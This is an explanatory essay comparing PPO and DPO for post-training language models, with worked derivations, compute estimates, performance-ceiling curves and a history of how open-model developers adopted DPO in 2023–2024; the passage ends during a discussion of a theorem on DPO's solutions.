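# Ease of Implementation and Performance Ceiling in the Choice of Post-Training Methods

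## PPO, DPO and the meaning of a performance ceiling

Post-training is everything developers do to a large language model after pretraining to make its answers useful, preferred or correct. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, since a list of similar questions is also a plausible continuation.

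Post-training methods differ greatly in how hard they are to run. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm: the model writes answers, a second system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which came out in May 2023, skips the writing and scoring and trains on a fixed set of compared answers. DPO is widely considered the easier of the two, but it is less clear whether it can reach the same quality, and the early evidence was conflicting. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the most successful products of the day, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks. Academics may have found the better method, or they may have settled on the one they had the resources to experiment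 with.

### Imitation, preferences and rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to imitate the answers by raising the probability of every token in them.

Good answers are expensive to write, though, and imitation carries no information about what makes an answer bad. People often find it easier to compare than to compose. So developers have the SFT model produce two answers to one prompt and ask a labeller which is better, and the result is a preference pair. (Labellers can also rank more answers at once. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give four to nine as the typical number in OpenAI's work, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.)

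To learn from such choices one needs a theory of how people make them. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

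If two answers have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on this property.

Nobody can observe r directly, but a developer can fit an approximation called a reward model. The standard method is to copy the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on the preference pairs with the loss −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is small when the reward model scores y_w well above y_l.

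### The objective that both methods share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for training a language model against human preferences in this way. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The objective has two terms:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

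Here π is the policy, RL's name for the model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

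The second term is needed because the reward model was trained on answers like the SFT model's, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. Without this penalty, the policy would drift away from such text and find strange answers that score highly but that no labeller would like. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer per prompt.

### One step of PPO

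*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which OpenAI designed for simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes actions and collects rewards. When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action.

The current policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model computes the probability of each token in those answers. PPO then includes the KL penalty in the reward by subtracting, for each token, β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

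A 300-token answer gets a single score, which doesn't show which tokens contributed to it or whether it was good for that prompt. PPO handles this with a value network (also called a critic), a second trained model that predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. The advantage is the reward that followed minus the value network's prediction. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, defines it as a measure of how good an action is relative to the average. Suppose an answer scores 0.9. If the value network predicted 0.4 at the outset, the answer's tokens get positive advantages on balance. If it predicted 1.2, they get negative ones on balance. In practice, PPO implementations blend predictions from several points along the answer, which makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

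Then the policy itself changes. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A_t be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A_t, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

with ε commonly around 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, and beyond that the objective is flat, so the gradient vanishes. For a negative advantage the incentive runs out at 0.08. The clip applies only to movement in the profitable direction. If an earlier update has pushed a token the wrong way, the full gradient remains to bring it back. Clipping lets the developer make several passes over one batch of expensive samples without the policy running away from the data on which the advantages rest. The value network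 gets an update too, towards the rewards that actually followed. After that the program discards the batch and samples a new one.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of each training step. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model that stays fixed for the whole run.

PPO thus needs four models, each usually a large language model in its own right. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, set out their roles much as in this table:

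| Model | What it supplies | In training? | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Reference model | token probabilities for the KL penalty | no | yes | yes |
| Reward model | one score per finished answer | no | yes | no |
| Value network | predicted reward at every token | yes | yes | no |

### How DPO gets rid of the loop

DPO needs only two of the four models and no sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the objective above using only algebra.

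Fix a reward function and suppose for a moment that the policy could be any probability distribution whatever. Then the objective has an exact solution, which earlier work had already found:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer y, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β, which for each prompt equals KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when π and π_opt coincide, so π_opt is the only optimum.

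The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, so Z is 2.79 and the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model and raises the best answer's probability to 0.80.

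With three answers this is a job for a pocket calculator. With real text it is hopeless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. This is where earlier users of the formula got stuck. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

So a policy that is optimal for some reward function also encodes that reward function, apart from the term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, because the model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. In the three-answer example, log(π_opt/π_ref) is 0.97 for the best answer and −1.03 for the worst. Neither number is the true reward, but the difference between them is 2, the same as the difference between the true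 rewards.

All that remains is to choose the policy that makes the labellers' choices most probable. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

It is the reward model's loss from before, with the log-ratio standing in for the reward. (Hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.)

Suppose a labeller has compared two summaries of a forum post, and β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. The reference model's log-probability, summed over tokens, is −40 for the summary the labeller preferred and −38 for the other. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some updates, the policy gives −37 and −43. The log-ratios are now +3 and −5, the implicit rewards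 are 0.3 and −0.5, and the gap between the rewards is 0.8. The predicted chance has risen to 69% and the loss has fallen to 0.371. The pair also has less influence on the policy, because the gradient is weighted by the predicted chance of the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the model degenerate.

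The same pair shows a weakness of DPO. If the policy instead gives −42 and −50, both summaries are less probable than under the reference model, the good one by a factor of about seven. Yet the loss is lower than before, at 0.313, because it depends only on the gap, which is now 1.0. The lost probability has gone to other text, about which the preference data contain no information. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that falling probabilities for both answers are a known problem with DPO. How much harm they do in practice is unclear, but he counts them as one possible reason why online methods can do better.

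There is also the question of what became of Z(x) in PPO, which never computes it either. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the log Z(x) term as a value function of the reference model. Leaving it out of PPO's objective would not change the best policy, but it could make the gradients very noisy, and a learned value function is one way to supply it. DPO always compares two answers to the same prompt, so the baseline drops out by subtraction. (Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, keeps PPO's sampling but uses the average score of a group of answers as the baseline.)

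In theory, PPO and DPO should arrive at the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio, with the same predicted preferences and the same optimal policy. If the two methods do produce different results, the cause must be something the proof leaves out, such as limited data or imperfect optimisation. The main suspected cause is the source of the answers used in training. PPO trains online, on answers that the current policy has just written. Basic DPO trains offline, on answers that an earlier model or a different one wrote before the run began. Besta and colleagues note that DPO cannot directly explore behaviour outside its dataset, and Lambert lists this as the largest of the proposed reasons for a lower ceiling.

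### What "easier" covers

People who call DPO easier can mean at least three different things: that it is simpler to implement and tune, that one run takes less compute, or that a team can do more runs.

Rafailov and colleagues print the DPO loss as a Python function with fewer than ten working lines. It needs only the log-probabilities that an ordinary training program already computes, plus those of the reference model. They used one set of default settings throughout, except that they raised β to 0.5 for summarisation. Other people found the tuning harder. According to Lambert, they took a while after the release to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Still, PPO requires much more: a fast text generator inside the training program, a reward model good enough to optimise against, a value network with its own loss, and settings for the clip, the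 penalty and the advantage estimates. A mistake in any of these can spoil a run without causing an error message.

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat a base model with no preference training. This is more likely a sign of how easily a PPO run goes wrong than evidence against PPO itself, because PPO came fairly close to DPO on summarisation, where they trained it themselves. Its summaries beat the human-written reference summaries 57% of the time, compared with 61% for DPO.

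Besta and colleagues count the compute used in each stage. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much as a forward pass. If all models are the same size and one unit is a forward pass over one token, PPO uses 10 units per token: 1 to generate it, 3 to run the reference, reward and value models over it, and 6 to update the policy and the value network. DPO uses 4 units, 3 for the policy and 1 for the reference model, and SFT uses 3. These figures are rough, because reward models can be much smaller than the policy (Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI used one of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size) and PPO often makes several passes over each batch.

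The difference in running time between PPO and DPO can be larger than the difference in computation, because a model has to generate its tokens in sequence. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 successive forward passes, whereas a training pass over existing text handles all its tokens together. Engineers can hide some of the wait by scoring finished answers while longer ones are still being generated, but that takes more memory and more complicated code. DPO also needs less memory. PPO trains two models, each of which needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while DPO trains only one. With DPO, a developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and unload that model, which Lambert estimates halves the peak memory.

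The number of runs a team can make also affects how close it gets to a method's ceiling. If a team has a budget of 100 units, and a PPO run costs 10 and a DPO run costs 4, it can make 10 PPO runs or 25 DPO runs, before allowing for PPO runs that fail. With 25 runs it can try different learning rates, values of β and data mixtures. Its best DPO model will then be close to the best that DPO can produce, while its best PPO model may still be some way short of PPO's ceiling. Lambert regards the lower barrier to experimenting as DPO's most important contribution. He also thinks the choice among DPO and its relatives matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that also holds for the choice between DPO and PPO, using the 15 extra runs to experiment with data could improve the model more than a better algorithm would.

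### Measuring a ceiling

A method's performance ceiling is the level it approaches as compute and tuning grow. To make this precise one needs a curve, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supply one. They worked with RL runs in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems, and they describe the success rate r after an amount of compute C as

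r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

The run starts at r₀ and levels off at A, which is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run needs 9 times C_mid to make 90% of its gain, and with B = 2 it needs only 3 times C_mid. C_mid and B therefore describe how efficiently a method approaches its ceiling, and a method can be efficient but have a low ceiling, or the reverse.

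In an invented example, two methods both start at r₀ = 0.2 with B = 1. The easy method has a ceiling of A = 0.6 and C_mid = 1, while the hard one has a ceiling of A = 0.75 and C_mid = 5.

| Compute C | Easy method | Hard method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 9.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The curves cross where 0.4/(C + 1) = 0.55/(C + 5), at C ≈ 9.7. A team that stops at C = 5 correctly measures the easy method as about six points ahead, and so picks the method with the lower ceiling. The two final scores don't show that the hard method may overtake the easy one, but the slopes suggest it, because at C = 5 the hard method is gaining about two and a half times as fast. In practice, researchers can fit the curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate.

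Such crossings do happen. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, while C_mid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. The original PPO paper has a milder case, though here PPO is the simpler method and ACER the more complicated one. PPO won 30 of 49 Atari games and ACER won 18 when Schulman and colleagues averaged reward over all of training. When they counted only the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

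Training runs are finite, so the ceiling A is always an extrapolation and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to their longest run, and it put the ceiling at 1.0 although the run was levelling off near 0.65. Repeated runs gave them an error margin of about 0.02 on A, so a one-point difference between two methods is within the margin of error. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, but many published comparisons of PPO and DPO don't hold both fixed. A also depends on the whole training recipe, including details such as numerical precision, so it can't be attributed to PPO alone.

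Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve only to RL, so applying it to DPO is an extrapolation. An online method can use more compute to generate new answers, whereas DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs uses it to make more passes over the same data, which soon add little. The comparison makes more sense if C stands for everything a team spends, including new preference data, tuning runs and failures. The formula then also accounts for ease of implementation, because a method that is awkward to implement and tune has a large C_mid, whatever its ceiling.

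### Three ways to read the popularity of an easy method

When most researchers in a field use the easier of two methods, one possible explanation is economic. Most teams may have budgets too small for the harder method to overtake the easier one, so the easier method gives them the better model. If so, the largest laboratories would use the harder method, and others would adopt it as compute gets cheaper. This fits quite well with the split Xu and colleagues noticed between PPO in commercial products and DPO on academic benchmarks.

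A less comfortable reading is that the community has locked itself into the worse method. Every paper on the easy method leaves behind code, datasets and known settings that make it easier still, while the hard method stays as awkward as it was. In the invented example, halving the easy method's C_mid moves the crossing from 9.7 to 11.5, whereas halving the hard method's lowers it to 3, within reach of many more teams. But no single team has much reason to improve the hard method, since it would do all the work and everyone else would share the benefit. Evidence of lock-in would be that teams neglect the hard method even when their budgets are well past the crossing, then switch quickly once somebody makes it practical.

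Alternatively, there may be no real gap between PPO and DPO. The two methods share an objective and, in theory, an optimum, so a measured difference could come from unequal data, starting models or care in tuning. If so, the difference should shrink in controlled comparisons. If DPO matches PPO once it trains on fresh samples from the current policy, then its loss function didn't cause the gap. But generating fresh samples accounts for much of the compute PPO uses, and DPO loses much of its ease of implementation if it needs them too.

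## How open-model developers came to use DPO, 2023–2024

In early 2023, nearly all open chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had been trained by imitation alone. *Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture by Lambert (2024), lists the main ones, including Alpaca, trained on 52,000 examples that its developers had generated with an OpenAI model, and Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. StableVicuna, released in late April 2023, was an exception because its developers ran PPO on public preference data in the standard way. Lambert calls it ahead of its time. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, he recalls that when the DPO paper came out a month later, many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most "aligned" open models had only had SFT.

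Some public data was available, so a complete lack of it was not the reason. Anthropic had published 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a preference pair, and in April more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, a public set of 161,443 messages with quality ratings.

### What made PPO hard to reproduce

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) gives three reasons why open groups had found OpenAI's pipeline so hard to reproduce: small implementation details can decide whether training is stable, the answers are hard to evaluate, and the models take a long time to train. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues eased the last two problems by returning to a task from a 2020 OpenAI paper, summarising Reddit posts in about 50 tokens. Even so, their paper, the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that results improve with model size, did not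 come out until March 2024, ten months after DPO.

Huang and colleagues list 25 details, 16 of which concern the reward model or PPO, the two parts that DPO leaves out. One is how to score summaries that never finish. The reward model learns to give a score only at the special token that marks the end of a text, and its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. If the policy uses up its 53 tokens without ending the summary, there is no valid score, and a program that uses the output at the last token anyway trains the policy on noise. They instead gave such summaries a fixed score of −1. Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratio ρ in PPO's objective differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

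Failures in RLHF training don't always show up in the reward curve. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and reached higher values of the RLHF objective than the other runs of that size. But GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policies ran whole sentences together without spaces. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained with the same learning rate, won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The team trained models of that size on eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time, and still had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory.

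### The DPO paper's own comparisons

In their most controlled experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, continue the opening words of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot the reward each policy earned against its KL divergence from the reference model. They tried four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

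This last result is evidence about those PPO runs more than about PPO's ceiling. The optimal policies for the shared objective earn the highest possible reward at each KL divergence, so a perfectly trained PPO policy with access to the true reward can't fall below DPO's curve. These policies did, which means they hadn't reached the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues had put some work into PPO, normalising the rewards and tuning the settings, so the experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise. But it doesn't show how well PPO could have done with more effort.

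On summarisation, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was four points higher than PPO's. When human raters compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, making the same comparison, chose DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. Rewording the prompt therefore changed the result by seven points, more than the gap between the two methods' win rates against human-written summaries. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, that gap was wider, with DPO winning 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

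"Direct Preference Optimization" tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. A team reading the paper in the summer of 2023 had good reason to try DPO, but no proof that it could produce a competitive chat model.

### Low learning rates and UltraFeedback

That proof took about five months because developers first had to find suitable data and low enough learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters.) The rate that became standard was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The DPO paper's appendix had already listed a default of 1 × 10⁻⁶, only twice as high. A team that carried over a typical SFT rate would have been much further off, since the first successful recipe used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, 40 times its rate for DPO.

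Data probably mattered more. UltraFeedback came out in October 2023, with 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from different language models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, so the set needed no human labellers. Later that month a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains much of the software for training them, released Zephyr-beta. The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a strong pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). Then they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

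Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with ten times as many parameters and trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, scored 6.19.

Zephyr and Xwin-LM started from different models, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the difference between DPO and PPO. Mistral's chat version of its 7B model already scored 6.84 without any preference training. Tunstall and colleagues tested DPO more fairly by scoring the same model after SFT alone (6.64) and after SFT plus one pass of DPO (7.00). When they instead trained it to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers, its score fell to 6.19, so some of DPO's gain came from comparing better answers with worse ones. They also warn that GPT-4 as a judge is biased towards models that learned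 from its output, and UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

### Tülu 2 and Mixtral

In November, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, showed that the recipe also worked on a model ten times larger. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, they applied it to Tülu 2, their fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. They copied Zephyr's settings and were surprised that training was stable at every size. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

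The gains were mostly in open-ended chat. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. The win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Scores for knowledge and reasoning changed little. The score for multilingual question answering fell from 53.6 to 35.8, which Ivison and colleagues link to the mostly English training data. The average over their main benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The answers also became about 40% longer, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher.

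In December 2023, Mistral AI, the French company behind Mistral 7B, gave DPO its most prominent success. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mistral trained the chat version of its new Mixtral model with SFT and then DPO, and the model's MT-Bench score of 8.30 made it the best open model that month. It ranked slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 on a public leaderboard based on human votes. Mixtral was a commercial product, so DPO was no longer used only by research groups.

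| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | PPO | 6.19 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | none | 6.84 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 |
| Zephyr-beta | 7B | DPO | 7.34 |
| Tülu 2 | 70B | none | 7.49 |
| Tülu 2 + DPO | 70B | DPO | 7.89 |
| Starling | 7B | online RL | 8.09 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 8 × 7B | DPO | 8.30 |

When Tülu 2 came out, the best open model on AlpacaEval was the 70-billion-parameter version of Xwin-LM, which had used PPO rather than DPO. But its developers had published neither a paper nor training details, as Lambert notes, so other teams had no recipe to copy.

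### The debate of late 2023

Tülu 2 set off an argument, mostly on Twitter in late November, about whether RL was needed at all. Lambert, who had worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, summarized it in early December in an Interconnects newsletter post, *Do we need RL for RLHF?* Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, had objected that DPO was a poor fit for a first round of training on real data because it involves neither exploration nor a reward. DPO's creators replied with ways to limit overfitting, a list of experiments the field should run, and new results. Sasha Rush, who had also worked on Zephyr, asked whether anything made PPO inherently necessary.

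The case for DPO was that it was accessible and seemed to be good enough. An open 70-billion-parameter model had roughly matched the original ChatGPT without RL. Lambert was cautious about how much credit the algorithm deserved. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and a search over settings, and thought it was partly chance that the breakthrough models used DPO. He wrote that PPO's real limits were unknown because it was so tricky to work with.

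Some evidence also favored RL. Starling's developers got strong results from online methods with their 7-billion-parameter model, while a preliminary DPO run gave no significant improvement over their starting model. Nvidia researchers also found that PPO did slightly better than DPO on their own preference data. Both comparisons had weaknesses. Starling's starting model had already been through a form of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add, as its developers acknowledged. Nvidia's DPO run used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which was 18 times Zephyr's. These DPO runs may have fallen as far below DPO's ceiling as the PPO runs in the DPO paper fell below PPO's ceiling.

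Lambert had gathered from many conversations that the leading closed laboratories trained their reward models separately from their policies, which DPO doesn't allow. He wondered whether this separation was important for stable training at scale. It lets a laboratory improve the reward model without changing the policy, or replace it for some prompts with another score, such as whether a piece of code runs. A developer using DPO would first have to turn those scores into preference pairs.

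The laboratories' practice is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because habit and earlier investment can keep a hard method in use as well as an easy one. ChatGPT came out six months before the DPO paper, so OpenAI had already built a working PPO pipeline and had less to gain from an easier method.

Lambert also asked whether DPO's implicit reward behaves like the score of an ordinary reward model. Huang and colleagues later tested this by training a DPO model and a reward model on the same summary comparisons in the same order. On held-out comparisons, DPO's implicit reward agreed with the labellers less often than the reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They trained both with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, six times the rate used for Zephyr's DPO training, which may explain part of the gap.

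### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Developers gave only brief reasons for choosing DPO. Ivison and colleagues chose it for "the simplicity of its implementation" and called it promising for large models because it avoids PPO's engineering complexity. Tunstall and colleagues stressed that their version needed no human annotation, involved no sampling during training and took only a few hours. Huang and colleagues called DPO more accessible and mentioned that popular libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL had implemented it. The fine-tuning section of *Mixtral of Experts* gives no reason for using DPO.

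Neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team reported a PPO run on the same data, and the Tülu 2 team (Ivison and colleagues) explicitly left that comparison to future work. Both teams had evidence that DPO worked, but not that it worked better than PPO. Ease of implementation is thus a documented motive for choosing DPO for Tülu 2 and a likely one for Zephyr.

It is an inference that the many smaller teams that followed chose DPO because it was easy to implement. Lambert made the same inference in his 2024 lecture, where he predicted that DPO models would outnumber all others because the method was extremely simple and fitted existing software for distributed training. The testimony also comes from a small group. Lambert co-authored both Zephyr and Tülu 2, and three of the PPO reproduction's five authors had worked on Zephyr.

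### Increasing returns and the hardware lottery

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how a market can settle on an inferior technology. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people use it. Each adopter chooses sensibly, but without considering how the choice affects later adopters.

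As an invented example, suppose DPO is worth 10 to the first team that uses it and gains 1 with each further user, while PPO starts at 4 and gains 3. The first team chooses DPO, 10 against 4. The second faces 11 against 4 and does the same, and so does every team after it. The eleventh team gets 20 from DPO, but would have got 34 from PPO if the first ten had used it. Arthur also showed that when adopters have different tastes, the order in which they happen to arrive can decide which technology wins.

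In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker similarly argued that an AI research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Chips that could train neural networks efficiently took decades to arrive. DPO had this kind of advantage because it runs on the same software as SFT. PPO also needs a fast text generator inside the training loop, and in 2024 Lambert still described generation as very slow without specialised tools.

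Increasing returns seem to explain part of DPO's spread in 2023, as each project made the next DPO project easier but did little for PPO. Ai2 used Zephyr's settings instead of searching for its own. Ai2 and Argilla, a data company, then released cleaned versions of UltraFeedback, and Argilla used one to retrain Zephyr. Chance may also have played a part. SLiC-HF, another method that does not use RL, came out slightly before DPO but never caught on, which Lambert attributes to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

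Increasing returns can't explain why DPO first took off, because PPO had the head start in May 2023. PPO had OpenAI's published results, at least two open libraries and a finished open model, StableVicuna, while DPO had one paper and no well-known recipe. On Arthur's account, a newcomer can win only if its merits outweigh the incumbent's lead. DPO's ease of use must therefore have been a large advantage from the beginning, even if later adoption increased it.

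Whether these teams were locked in to DPO or chose it sensibly depends on what PPO could have given them for the same money and effort. Compute for a single run was probably not the main obstacle at 7 billion parameters. Zephyr's experiments took at most about 64 GPU-hours each. At a rough 10 units of compute per token for PPO against 4 for DPO, a comparable PPO run would take 160 GPU-hours, or somewhat more with slow generation, which a company like Hugging Face could afford. The engineering and the failed runs were a larger obstacle. Much of that work has to be done only once if somebody publishes a working recipe, so lock-in could do the most damage there. At 70 billion parameters, the hardware was also a limit. Lambert reports that a 512-core TPU system, the size on which Ai2 had trained Tülu 2 with DPO, could barely hold a policy and a second model of that size.

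The teams chose well if PPO would have given a worse model even after reasonable tuning, but it would be lock-in if PPO would have given a better model with the resources they had and they never tried it because everyone else's code and data were for DPO. Ai2, at least, soon tried PPO. By May 2024, six months after Tülu 2, Lambert was presenting the laboratory's first results from running both methods on the same data.

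## The Tsinghua comparison: PPO after careful tuning

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, published a detailed case for PPO. They wanted to know why DPO led the academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Part of their answer was that PPO had been poorly tuned. They also argued that DPO's loss has a flaw that tuning does not remove. They tested both ideas on 2023 models with up to 34 billion parameters, mainly Llama 2 and Code Llama, its version for programming.

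### A theorem about DPO's solutions

The theorem assumes that PPO fits a reward model to the preference data as well as possible and then optimises perfectly against it. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could reach this way also minimises the DPO loss on the same data, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise that loss.

The first half follows from DPO's derivation, in which β times an optimal policy's log-ratio to the reference model stands in for the reward. Putting PPO's policy into the DPO loss therefore gives the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. No other policy can do better, because every policy's log-ratio is a possible reward function. If PPO can find a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, that policy also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO doesn't avoid such errors by leaving out the reward model.

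For the second half they give an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, however the policy divides its probability between answers 1 and 3. The policy can therefore put 0.9 on answer 3, which no labeller has seen. PPO can't do this, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, and answer 3 has a reference probability of zero.

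### The zero in the example

A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. It computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every probability is positive. The strict half of the theorem therefore fails for real models. Any such policy is PPO's optimum for some reward function (β times the policy's own log-ratio), and if the policy minimises the DPO loss, that reward function minimises the reward model's loss. The two sets are the same, as Rafailov and colleagues had said.

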